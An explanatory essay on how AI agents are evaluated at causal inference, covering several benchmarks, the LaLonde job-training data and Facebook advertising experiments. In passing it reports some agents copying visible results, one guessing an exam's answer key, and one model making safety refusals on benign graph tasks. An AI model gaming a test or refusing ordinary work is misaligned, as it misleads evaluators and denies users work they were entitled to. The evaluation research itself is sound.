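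Kimi's mistake came from trying to guess the exam's answer key, not from its causal reasoning. It might not make the same mistake for a client, who has no answer key.

### What twelve agents got right and wrong

Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents two exams, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in proportions based largely on published studies and existing benchmarks. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with noisier measurements and more questions about identification and effects.

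Agents almost always recovered the graph from the story. The realistic exam has 17 tasks of this kind, and the agents got the graph exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six misses were safety refusals by one model.

They were much less consistent about whether a question had an answer. The realistic exam has 16 unanswerable questions, as well as 18 answerable ones with a short definite answer such as yes, no or the sign of an effect. The results for three of the agents were:

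| Agent | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the exception. Several other agents that got nearly every answerable question right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The agents mostly make one specific mistake rather than being overconfident in general. They treat an instrument as enough to identify the average effect. Across both exams, the agents claimed 796 times that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't. In 502 of those cases, the scene's main pattern was an instrument, and in another 243 the graph had an instrument-like variable elsewhere. Most of the agents can decline, since ten of the twelve did so more than 92% of the time on a different unanswerable pattern in the hard exam.

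An applied researcher might also use the instrument and report that her estimate covers only the farms whose decision depended on the subsidy. The exam gives no partial credit for that, because any number counts as wrong when the correct answer is to decline. This rule is reasonable for an automatic grader, but the resulting score doesn't separate agents that misunderstand instruments from agents that are willing to add an assumption.

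The agents also made the opposite mistake, declining to answer 261 times when the question had an answer. Many of these scenes had the front-door pattern. Suppose a hidden confounder affects both playing a game and staying subscribed. Suppose also that playing affects retention only by getting members to watch more, and that the confounder affects viewing only through playing. An analyst can then estimate the game's effect on viewing and, adjusting for playing, viewing's effect on retention. Combining the two gives the game's effect on retention despite the hidden confounder. Agents often noticed the hidden confounder and stopped there. They can't simply learn to ignore everything that happens after treatment, because this method requires later viewing, which would be a bad control in an ordinary adjustment.

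Intervals were every agent's weakest point. The 95% intervals for effects contained the true value 56% of the time on the realistic exam and 37% on the hard exam. Even when the data had no measurement noise, they contained it only 79% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true value but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in these cases would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. Perrett and colleagues found the same problem in nearly all of their Codex scripts. For someone using an agent on real data, this may matter more than the other mistakes, because a narrow interval around a plausible estimate gives no sign that anything is wrong.

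### Reading a story or knowing a subject

An agent could pass the irrigation question without knowing anything about soil, because the story includes every causal link. The near-perfect graph recovery therefore shows that agents can turn a clear description into a diagram. Leban and colleagues use graph recovery in roughly this way, to check that the stories match their graphs.

Leban and colleagues also tested whether agents were relying on prior knowledge. Some of the variable pairs come from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from the web, so an agent might recognise them. They changed the story and the variable names while keeping everything else matched, and they report that the results stayed stable. Both agents in the comparison recovered the graph perfectly in its four graph tasks.

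The stable results are good evidence that agents don't pass by recalling familiar pairs. But if the results hardly depend on the story's subject, we can't learn much from the exam about how well an agent knows any subject. It appears to measure reading and causal reasoning more than domain knowledge.

Another difference from real work probably matters more. CausalDS tests what an agent does about a hidden confounder it has been told about, but not whether it would have thought of one. In the irrigation scene, the agent learns from the story that permeability affects both irrigation and erosion and that nobody recorded it. In world B, nobody tells the agent that enthusiasts exist. It would have to think of enthusiasm on its own, from what it knows about people who subscribe to streaming services, and then realise that the file has no column for it.

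### Why evaluators worry about real names

Evaluators could test domain knowledge by using real variables and leaving out the story, but an agent may then remember the answer. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) made an influential version of this argument about the language models of the time.

Zečević and colleagues give the example that temperature falls as altitude rises. A scientist can learn this by measuring both in many places and applying a method with stated assumptions, while a language model can learn it from a Wikipedia article. Observational data can't settle a causal question without assumptions, but a model trained only on text can still answer some causal questions because people have already written many causal conclusions down. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is repeating one of these conclusions.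 This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since people write down false conclusions too.

Another of their examples shows why recall isn't always a fault. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. Zečević and colleagues are certain that chocolate doesn't produce laureates, and they suggest that national wealth explains both. The data they discuss have no column for wealth, so they drew on outside knowledge, as any good analyst would. An agent that had only read about wealth and research could make the same suggestion. Recalling that rich countries can afford both chocolate and laboratories improves an analysis, but an agent that recalls the published estimate doesn't need to do one. An evaluator who sees only the final number can't tell which kind of recall the agent used.

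### What happens when the names disappear

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, measured how much models depend on familiar names. They took 1,500 questions from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no causal questions that come with the probabilities needed to answer them. They replaced each variable's name with a placeholder, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, and left the rest of the question alone. A model that reasons from the probabilities should do equally well on both versions. The average results for five small models were:

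| Type of question | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| What the data show | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Effects of interventions | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Average treatment effects (a subset of interventions) | 72.0% | 61.3% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The drop was largest for familiar topics, at 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for smoking. Accuracy rose by about 9 points in stories about water. In CLadder's questions with nonsense words as variables, the placeholders made almost no difference on average. Nine larger models lost an average of 6.7 points on the intervention questions, so larger models still had the problem.

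This is good evidence that the names helped the models answer, but it is weaker evidence about agents. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the small models did little better than chance on most of these problems even with the names. Yu and Zhou also made the larger models give only the answer, without writing out their reasoning or running code. An agent that can do the calculation may rely less on familiar names. The CausalDS swap test suggests this, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

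Yu and Zhou found larger drops for the small models, of 27 and 11 points, on two benchmarks of everyday cause and effect. But these questions don't supply a causal model, and the placeholders replaced every noun. If "the glass fell on the floor" becomes "the X1 fell on the X2", even a person couldn't tell whether X1 broke. These drops may only show that the nouns contained information needed for the answer.

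### Should an agent's knowledge count as evidence?

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's background knowledge out of the formal analysis unless a person approves it. Causal discovery means working out from data which variables affect which. If an agent adds an arrow to a graph because it seems plausible, nobody looking at the finished graph can tell whether the arrow came from the data, the agent's training text, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the agent made up. An agent could also keep loosening a statistical threshold until the hidden variable it expected appeared.

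Zheng and colleagues would still let an agent explain what variables measure, suggest assumptions and warn about implausible interpretations. Their system, causal-learn+, records the agent's suggestions, the user's choices and the algorithm's output separately. A suggestion becomes an assumption only when a user or an expert adopts it.

Estimating an effect requires outside knowledge, though. In the viewing example, somebody has to say when the viewing took place and what follows from that. Zheng and colleagues' rule still helps, because a person can check a stated reason such as "I left this column out because it covers the month after the game." Without a reason, the same choice could come from understanding, memory or luck.

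### Testing meaning without giving away the answer

Evaluators therefore have to choose between preventing recall and testing knowledge. Masked names remove the knowledge an analyst would use, and real names on well-known data may let the agent remember the result. Several designs fall in between:

| What the agent gets | Could it recall the answer? | Does it need to know what the variables mean? |
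|---|---|---|
| Columns named x1, x2 and so on, with invented numbers | No | No |
| Invented scene with the causal links in the story, as in CausalDS | No | Only as far as the story explains it |
| Realistic names and invented numbers, with no story | Only the general relationship | Yes |
| Real names and data from a well-known study | Yes | Only if it doesn't recall the answer |

Evaluators can also disguise a real dataset, as with the job-training data in the next section, or compare an agent's choice of control variables with those in published studies.

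Simulated data with realistic variable names but no story come closest to testing what an analyst needs to know, but they again leave the correct answer open to dispute. The programmer knows which equations she wrote, but the agent has to infer the relationships from the names, and experts might disagree about what the names imply. The invented effects could also contradict the real world. If the simulated data show smoking protecting people's lungs, the grader would mark an agent wrong for sensibly distrusting the result.

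A test based on timing avoids most of this disagreement. An evaluator could give an agent the viewing data twice in separate sessions, tell it that there are no other confounders, and change only "month after" to "month before" in the column's name. The right answer changes from 6 points to 2. An agent that gives the same estimate both times isn't using the name. No agent can have memorised either answer, because the numbers are invented. But this would test only the easiest part of understanding the variables, since an agent could pass every such pair and still fail to notice that a file has no column for enthusiasm.

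## Real data with an answer from an experiment

A simulated dataset contains only the relationships its designer thought of. For a few real datasets, a randomized experiment has measured the effect, so an evaluator can check an agent's answer against the experimental result.

Researchers usually do this with a within-study comparison, which has four steps:

1. Run an experiment and estimate the effect by comparing the treated group with the randomly chosen control group.
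2. Set the control group aside.
3. Replace it with people who went untreated for ordinary reasons, such as people in a national survey.
4. Give the analyst the treated group and the replacement group, and see whether she recovers the experiment's estimate.

The experimental and observational estimates use the same treated people, so they can differ only in how they estimate what would have happened to those people without the treatment. The experiment estimates this directly from its control group, while the analyst has to infer it from people who may be very different.

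### The job-training data

The best-known case comes from the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme of the 1970s that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The organisers chose at random who got it. The men in the programme were former addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the male control group with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS).

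In the experiment, training raised the men's 1978 earnings by $886 on average. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the regression methods of the time, with all the available controls, put the effect at −$1,228 using the PSID men and −$805 using the CPS men, so an analyst without the experiment would have concluded that training lowered earnings. Other regressions gave different estimates, and tests of how well each one fitted the data were little help in choosing between them.

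Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later reanalyzed LaLonde's data, keeping only the men with recorded earnings for 1974. In this smaller sample, which most later work uses, the experimental effect is $1,794.

| | Trained men | Experimental controls | CPS men | PSID men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 185 | 260 | 15,922 | 2,490 |
| Average age | 26 | 25 | 33 | 35 |
| Married | 19% | 15% | 71% | 87% |
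| High school dropouts | 71% | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| Average earnings in 1975 | $1,530 | $1,270 | $13,650 | $19,060 |
| Trained men's 1978 earnings minus this group's | – | $1,794 | −$8,498 | −$15,205 |

Holland's formula splits an observed gap into the effect and the difference that would have existed anyway, and the experiment supplies the effect. For the CPS men, the formula gives −8,498 = 1,794 − 10,292. The CPS men earned about $10,300 more than the trained men would have earned without training. For the PSID men, the difference is about $17,000, and an analyst has to remove nearly all of that difference to see an effect of $1,794.

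Dehejia and Wahba (1998), in *Propensity Score Matching Methods for Non-experimental Causal Studies*, compared each trained man only with survey men who had a similar propensity score. Most of the survey men had steady jobs and would never have joined a training programme. Dehejia and Wahba reported that matching reduced the bias and gave estimates close to the experimental one.

### Was the match partly luck?

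Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with a range of modern methods. With the CPS men as the comparison group, several methods came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. On LaLonde's original male sample, which has no 1974 earnings, most estimates were negative even after they restricted the comparison to similar men. They conclude that Dehejia and Wahba's sample combined with the CPS men looks like an outlier in how well it reproduces the experiment.

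They also ran a placebo test, in which the analyst estimates the effect of a treatment on something it can't have affected. Training couldn't have changed what the men earned in 1975, before it began, so the right answer is zero. The experimental data gave estimates close to zero. With the survey men as the comparison group, every method gave a large negative estimate, so the trained men had already been earning less than survey men who looked similar on the other variables.

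This may only mean that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis adjusts for. It could also mean that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, affects both who trains and what they earn. In that case, the estimate's close match with $1,794 is partly a coincidence, and an agent that reproduces the estimate gets the right answer from an analysis whose main assumption fails.

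An estimate of the average effect can also be accurate when the estimates for particular people are not. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training for each trained man, given his characteristics. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental data, and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS comparison group. More than a quarter of the CPS estimates were negative, although their average was about right. An agency that used the CPS estimates to decide whom to train would turn away many men who would probably have benefited.

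### How exact is the answer key?

The $1,794 is itself an estimate from 445 men, with a standard error of $671, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about $480 to $3,110. Answers of $1,000 and $2,500 from two agents would both fall inside it. The interval slightly overstates the uncertainty in comparing an agent's answer with the experimental estimate, because chance differences in how the 185 trained men fared affect the experimental and observational estimates alike. Even so, the experiment can show that an answer of −$8,498 is wrong much more reliably than it can rank two plausible answers.

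The answer also depends on which men the question covers. To improve overlap, Imbens and Xu dropped trained men who had no good counterparts in the surveys, then recalculated the experimental effect for those who remained. It was $1,911 for the men they could compare with the CPS and $306 for those they could compare with the PSID, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An agent that dropped the same men and correctly reported $306 would be 83% off if an evaluator marked it against $1,794. The evaluator has to drop those men from the experiment too before marking.

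### Netflix's disguised test

Chou and colleagues tested oci-agent on these data. They gave it the records of the trained men and of a comparison group from either PSID or CPS, and asked for the average effect of training on the trained men.

The danger was that the model could recognise the study and give a perfect answer without analysing the data. LaLonde's paper has more than 3,000 citations, and teachers often use the data. One public tutorial, *Causal Inference Methods illustrated using Repeated and Injudicious use* of the LaLonde datasets, prints the answer, 1,794, and its standard error.

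Chou and colleagues therefore disguised the data in three ways:

- They resampled the rows at random with replacement, so each new dataset contains some men more than once and others not at all.
- They renamed the columns.
- They shifted the trained men's earnings, which moves the true effect by the same amount. The shifts ranged from minus two to plus two times the original effect, so the true effect could be anything from −$1,794 to $5,382.

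The shift also made it possible to check whether a model was reciting the published figure of $1,794. Plotted against the shift, a model's answers would have a slope of 0 if it recited that figure and 1 if it analysed the data correctly. The measured slope was about 0.8, so moving the true effect by $1,000 moved the answer by about $800. The answers were almost never very close to $1,794.

That is good evidence against simple recitation. A slope below 1 could still reflect a partial pull towards a remembered number, or just careless arithmetic. Chou and colleagues ran the check on a model with the data pasted into its prompt, not on the full agent. The full agent calculates its estimate in a notebook, so it has less opportunity to recite, but if it recognised the disguised data, it could still favour choices known to work on them.

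The main test used 20 disguised datasets for each comparison group and the same five levels of scaffolding as the test on the 2016 competition data. Only the full scaffold was reasonably accurate, with a median error of 52% with the PSID men and 19% with the CPS men. Even when told to use double machine learning, models that wrote and ran their own code could not reliably keep their errors below 100%, which is the error from always answering zero.

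### What errors of 52% and 19% mean

Chou and colleagues compare each estimate with the true effect in its own disguised dataset. If that effect is $1,794, the median errors are about $930 and $340.

| | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the raw comparison | $16,999 | $10,292 |
| Agent's median error | about $930 | about $340 |
| Answer if that much too low | about $860 | about $1,450 |
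| Answer if that much too high | about $2,730 | about $2,130 |

In both comparisons, the agent removed around 95% of the bias in the raw gap, which is impressive, but a decision-maker also needs to know how much error is left. Suppose training costs $1,300 a person and an agency will fund it only if it raises a year's earnings by more than that. If the agent makes its median error, meaning half of its errors are larger, the agency still makes the right choice with the CPS comparison but could easily cancel a programme that works with the PSID comparison.

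The agent's $340 error on the CPS data is about as small as anyone could expect. With a standard error of $671, even a new experiment of the same size would miss the true effect by more than $450 half the time. However, the $340 is measured against an answer key based on the original experiment's estimate, which may itself be off by several hundred dollars.

The CPS result also comes from the combination that Imbens and Xu single out as unusually favourable. LaLonde's original sample would be a harder test, and the same disguise would work on it. The agent's errors on the PSID data matter less if users heed its warnings, because the workflow's critic certified only one of those estimates.

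The test covers only part of an analyst's job. Imbens and Xu point out that all ten background variables describe the men before training, so an analyst should adjust for every one. The agent therefore loses little when the columns are renamed, but the test can't show whether it would recognise a bad control. It mainly tests whether the agent can adjust for large differences when few of the untreated men resemble the treated ones.

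### Hundreds of advertising experiments

One dataset may be unusual, so larger collections of experiments are more informative. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared experimental and observational estimates for 663 Facebook advertising experiments. Many of these experiments tracked more than one outcome, such as page views and purchases, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advert's target audience into a test group and a control group. Nobody in the control group saw the advert, and people in the test group saw it only if they used Facebook during the campaign and the advert won an automated auction against other adverts. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. As in the irrigation example, dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the share of the test group that saw the advert gives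 the effect on the people who saw it.

Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the advert with those who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have had to do. Unlike LaLonde's survey men, the comparison users belonged to the same target audience, and Facebook recorded both groups' outcomes in the same way over the same weeks.

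The researchers had more than 5,000 variables about each user, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond. They adjusted for these with double machine learning and with a method that groups users by propensity score. They reported the results as lift, the extra purchases (or other actions) as a percentage of those people would have made anyway.

| Median lift | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | Final steps, such as buying |
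|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Propensity score groups | 173% | 176% | 64% |

Errors for single campaigns were larger than the medians suggest, because some estimates were much too high and others much too low. With double machine learning, the median error for final steps was 57 percentage points, compared with a median true lift of 5%. About three quarters of the estimates differed from the experimental result with statistical significance, so noise in the experiments doesn't explain these errors.

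In about four out of five cases, the adjusted estimate was closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison was. Gordon and colleagues attribute the remaining error more to the data than to the methods. Facebook chose who saw an advert using details of each auction that it didn't keep, so no later analyst could adjust for them.

The template in oci-agent uses a closely related estimator. An agent could run it perfectly on data like these and still report that an advert raised purchases by 24% when the true figure was 5%. Advertising may be an especially hard case, though, because the platform targets people it expects to respond. The errors were still large for campaigns aimed at new customers, but smaller than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Netflix members who choose to play a game select themselves in a different way, and the Facebook results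 don't show whether the resulting bias is larger or smaller.

### Turning a trial into observational data

An evaluator who has only a randomized trial can turn its data into observational data by selectively deleting records. Bynum and Cho call this biased sampling of randomized data and list it among the standard ways to build a causal benchmark. The outcomes are real, and the evaluator invents only the rule for deleting records.

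Suppose a company randomly gives a new feature to half of its 2,000 heavy viewers and half of its 2,000 light viewers. The feature raises retention from 90% to 92% among heavy viewers and from 70% to 80% among light viewers, so the average effect is 6 percentage points. The evaluator then keeps 75% of the heavy viewers who got the feature but 25% of those who didn't, and does the reverse for light viewers.

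| | Records kept with the feature | Records kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers | 750, of whom 92% stayed | 250, of whom 90% stayed |
| Light viewers | 250, of whom 80% stayed | 750, of whom 70% stayed |
| Everyone | 1,000, of whom 89% stayed | 1,000, of whom 75% stayed |

The raw gap is now 14 points. An agent that compares heavy viewers with heavy viewers and light with light finds effects of 2 and 10 points, which average to the correct 6. If the evaluator also deletes the column for viewing, the data have a hidden confounder whose strength the evaluator knows. The evaluator doesn't know this in a within-study comparison, because nobody knows exactly why the survey men differ from the trained men.

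For the trial's answer to stay valid, the deletion rule has to preserve the mix of people, or the evaluator has to recalculate the answer for the new mix. If the evaluator had kept only 25% of the light viewers without the feature, the file would contain 1,000 heavy viewers and 500 light ones. The average effect among them would be (2 × 1,000 + 10 × 500) / 1,500, or about 4.7 points. The evaluator would then mark an agent wrong for correctly reporting 4.7 instead of 6.

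Deleting records also makes estimates noisier, and the selection is only as realistic as the deletion rule. The evaluator in this example based the rule on viewing because the company had recorded it. The evaluator couldn't have used enthusiasm, the confounder in world B, because nobody had recorded it.

### Why paired tests are scarce

A paired test needs an experiment and observational data on the same treatment, outcome and kind of person. Companies and governments rarely collect both, because once they have run the experiment, they have little reason to answer the same question with a less reliable method.

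Companies may also delete the records. An earlier version of Gordon and colleagues' study covered 850 experiments. By the time they added double machine learning, Facebook's data-retention rules had removed the user records for some of them, leaving 563. These yield 663 comparisons because some experiments tested several versions of a campaign. Outsiders can't test their own agents on such private records, and public datasets, such as LaLonde's, are the ones models are most likely to have seen in training.

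Medicine could provide more of these tests. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run, then apply its rules on eligibility, treatment and follow-up to existing health records. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of causal systems built from several language models, describes one that divides this work among agents in the roles of trialist, informatician, clinician and statistician. If hospitals have already run the trial, an evaluator could compare the agents' estimate with its result. But the patients in the records may be older than those in the trial or take their pills less regularly, so the two results could differ even if the agents had adjusted for every confounder.

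*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) examines whether information that agents retrieve helps to predict who will benefit most from a treatment. Its pilot compared agents that share a workspace with agents that work in isolated sessions. After correction for the number of tests, seven of the 188 paired tests showed a significant difference, five favouring the shared workspace and two favouring isolated sessions. The comparison is useful for choosing a workflow, but it does not show whether an agent given observational data would reach the experimental answer.

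Experiments don't cover a random sample of causal questions. People run them where randomizing is practical, and ask agents about observational data mostly where it isn't. Gordon and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to advertisers who chose not to experiment. The job-training data are even further from most business questions, because they concern men with almost no earnings in a programme half a century ago. An agent that estimates the effect well on these data has shown that it can deal with one kind of selection, but other datasets may have different kinds.

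A company with many old A/B tests could build its own paired tests, as Gordon and colleagues did at Facebook. The users in them would at least resemble the ones the company wants to study, and an agent is unlikely to have memorised the results if they were never published. But some treatments can't be randomized, such as whether a Netflix member plays a game. Netflix could randomize who sees an advert for the game, but that would reveal the effect of playing only for members who play because of the advert.

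## Published studies as answer keys

Researchers have used experiments to answer only a few causal questions, but they have published observational studies of many others. An evaluator can give an agent the question and data from one of these studies and compare the agent's analysis with the published one. The answer key, called the reference analysis, is either the published analysis or a version the evaluator has tidied up.

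The agent's score then measures how closely it agrees with expert practice, not whether it is right. Suppose an analyst had published a study of the game in world B. With no column for enthusiasm, she would have reported an effect of ten percentage points, and an agent that also reported ten would get full marks even though the true effect is zero. The job-training data could have produced an even worse key. An economist who had only the trained men and the PSID men might well have published −$1,228, and an agent that reported the experimental answer of $886 would have failed.

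Agreement with experts is still worth measuring. Authors usually know their subject well, and reviewers have checked their study designs for flaws, so an agent that often departs from published studies without a good reason probably can't be trusted with a new question.

### Reproducing an analysis

The evaluator can describe the published method and ask the agent to carry it out, or give the agent only the question and let it choose a method. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues) takes the first approach, using 48 papers in economics and political science.

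A language model read each paper, wrote a description of its methods and made blank copies of its tables. The agent got the description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It couldn't see the paper, the results or the original code. In early versions that let agents see the results, the agents often just copied them.

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already found all 48 papers fully reproducible with the authors' own code. A program compared the agents' tables with the published ones cell by cell. The most important cells contain the regression coefficients, which measure how the outcome changes with each variable.

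| Agent | Coefficients with the right sign, among those it produced | The same, counting missing ones as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 85% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 58% |

The three best agents matched the published sign more than 85% of the time, and more than 70% of their coefficients (over 80% for the best agent) fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Matching the sign is fairly easy, since always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Taking the right-hand column into account also changes the ranking, because the agent with the most accurate coefficients left out more of them than Claude did.

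GPT-5.4 got 91% of the signs right in one scaffold and 78% in another, but it also worked longer in the first, about 35 minutes per paper compared with 8.

Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 in Codex, one of the agents they were testing, trace the mismatches to their source. It attributed the largest share to the papers, which often left out details the agent needed. One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed Democrats were coded as 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, which was correct. Neither agent could have known the correct code from the description, so part of the score reflects how clearly the papers were written and how well the agent guessed.

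The scores also vary from run to run. When two of the agents repeated 20 papers, more than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade across three attempts. But about half of the individual coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error between two runs of the same agent. Ranking two similar agents therefore requires several runs of each.

An agent that does well on this test can turn a written plan into working code on messy data, which is useful. But the original researchers already did the identification when they chose what to compare and which variables to adjust for, so the agent only has to carry out their plan.

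### Grading the choice of design

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent. It contains 174 queries about 139 datasets from 73 published papers and three textbooks. For each query, the agent gets a causal question in plain language, a data file and a description of the columns. It has to return a specification of the research design and, separately, an estimate with its standard error.

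The specification includes the strategy, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the controls, and any details particular to the design, such as which column is the instrument. A program checks each field against the reference, and the specification counts as correct only if every field passes.

The agent must control for a minimal sufficient set, which is the smallest set of variables that identifies the effect, and must leave out everything on a list of bad controls. It may control for any other variables. In the viewing example, the minimal set might be viewing in the month before the game came out, and viewing in the month after would be a bad control. An agent that adjusted for earlier viewing and age would pass, because age does no harm. One that adjusted only for age would fail, as would one that adjusted for viewing in both months.

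On these queries, a state-of-the-art language model named the right strategy in 81% of cases, but got the whole specification right in only 38%. An earlier run of OpenAI's GPT-5, on a version with 173 queries, had a similar gap:

| Design | What the analyst compares | Queries | Strategy right | Whole specification right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | The change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group | 67 | 82% | 25% |
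| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, such as narrow winners and losers of an election | 44 | 93% | 39% |
| Conditional exogeneity (unconfoundedness) | Treated and untreated cases with the same recorded characteristics | 39 | 77% | 28% |
| Instrumental variable | Cases that an instrument pushed towards treatment with cases that it didn't | 22 | 86% | 27% |

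The remaining query was a randomized trial, which GPT-5 got right.

GPT-5 recognised unconfoundedness least often. Sawarni and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to infer the strategy from context, without an explicit feature such as a cutoff to indicate it. The unconfoundedness queries are the most relevant ones for a company whose agent mainly adjusts for recorded characteristics, as Netflix's does. They all come from textbooks, because the papers came from three collections of political-science studies that used the other designs.

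### The voting example

Sawarni and colleagues illustrate the task with data from a study of whether voting is a habit. Around the November 2007 municipal elections, a mail campaign sent letters to randomly chosen households. The question is how voting in November affected a person's chance of voting in the January 2008 primary, among people whose November turnout the letters changed.

Comparing November voters with non-voters would give a misleading answer, since people who care about politics tend to vote in both elections. The letters are a good instrument because the campaign assigned them at random. Suppose, using invented figures, the letters raised turnout by 8 percentage points in November and 1 point in January. If they affected the January vote only by getting people to vote in November, then voting in November raised those people's January turnout by 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

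The column names are easy to misread. The "treatmen" column records which letter each household got, so it is the instrument. The treatment is the "voted" column, which sounds like an outcome.

However, the wording of the question reveals a lot about which method to use. An agent that reads about people whose turnout was "changed by the study's experimental encouragement" has nearly been told to use an instrument. Sawarni and colleagues could hardly have left this detail out because, as in the irrigation scene, the instrument alone can't give the average effect on everybody.

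### Where GPT-5 lost marks

| Part of the specification | Right |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 95% |
| Fields particular to the design | 88% |
| Strategy | 84% |
| Treatment | 80% |
| Controls | 70% |
| Estimand | 61% |
| All six | 30% |

GPT-5 looks worse in the bottom row than in the others because a single wrong part fails the whole specification. The 121 failed specifications averaged 1.7 wrong parts out of six.

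The estimand was wrong in 67 of those 121. An agent can make this error just by mislabelling its result, since dividing 1 by 8 gives 12.5 points whether the agent calls that the effect on everybody or only on the people the letters persuaded. But a campaign that took 12.5 points as the average for all voters could badly misjudge what a larger mailing would do.

When choosing control variables, GPT-5 left out a necessary one 36 times and included a bad one 17 times. It made both mistakes on only one query, so the two errors seem largely separate.

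GPT-5's estimates were much better than its specifications. The median error was 16%, and 82% of the estimates fell inside the reference's 95% interval. Since only 30% of the specifications were fully correct, GPT-5 must have reached an acceptable estimate from a faulty specification on about half of the queries. Some of the faults probably had little effect on the estimate, and some of the intervals may have been wide enough to include estimates from poor analyses. An evaluator who checked only the estimates would have passed all of these answers, which is a good reason to score estimates and specifications separately.

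Sawarni and colleagues also measure how far the agent's confidence interval overlaps the reference's, dividing the length the two share by the total length they cover. If the reference interval runs from 2 to 6 and the agent's from 4 to 8, they share 2 units out of 6, so the overlap is 0.33. GPT-5's median overlap was 0.55. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because an agent whose interval runs from 3 to 5 would score only 0.5 despite having the same estimate as the reference. In two of the 173 queries, GPT-5 and the reference found statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

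### Real studies are harder than textbook ones

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also test the choice of method, and they include easier material for comparison. Their 300 or so queries come in three parts:

- For real studies, they took the data and results from published papers, and rewrote the authors' code in Python where they could get it.
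- For textbook examples, they edited existing questions to remove any words that named the method or the estimand.
- For synthetic scenarios, they simulated the data and had a GPT model invent the column names, the background and the question.

The paper tested models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 Fast. None of these is a current leading model, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores.

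GPT-5-mini's average F1 score for choosing the method was 54 out of 100 on the real studies, compared with 82 on each of the textbook and synthetic sets. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to the real studies' additional variables, messier data and more complicated designs. The textbook examples may also have been in the model's training data, but that probably isn't the main reason, because the model scored just as well on the synthetic ones, which can't have been.

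On the real studies, even the weakest models could tell what the question was about:

| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84% | 93% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79% | 95% | 55% |
| o3 | 65 | 83% | 95% | 52% |

GPT-4o-mini identified the treatment as often as o3 did, but it tended to use ordinary regression regardless of which method the study required. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent designed to prevent this by having the model work through a decision tree to pick a method, and evaluates it on CauSciBench.

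Treatment and outcome scores are close to GPT-5's in CausalReasoningBenchmark, and in both benchmarks models do worse on controls. Two groups found this with different questions and mostly different models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either benchmark.

### When more than one design is defensible

One query in CauSciBench is "What is the effect of education on earnings?" The data come from a 1976 survey of young American men, and the answer key comes from a 1993 study by the economist David Card, who used the presence of a nearby four-year college as an instrument. The reference answer is 0.132 on a logarithmic scale, or about 14% higher wages for each extra year of education.

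An agent could reasonably disagree. The instrument can reveal the effect only for men whose education depended on having a college nearby, but the question isn't limited to them. An agent that estimated the effect on everyone by adjusting for the men's recorded characteristics would be answering the question as written. It would have to defend the assumption that nothing unrecorded, such as ability, affects both schooling and wages. An agent that used Card's design would have to defend it too, because families who live near colleges may differ from those who don't.

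The marking is also stricter than the precision of the reference justifies. Acharya and colleagues accept an estimate within 5% of the reference, which here means between about 0.125 and 0.139. But the reference has a standard error of 0.049, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. An agent that answered 0.12 would fail, even though its answer is only about a quarter of a standard error from the reference.

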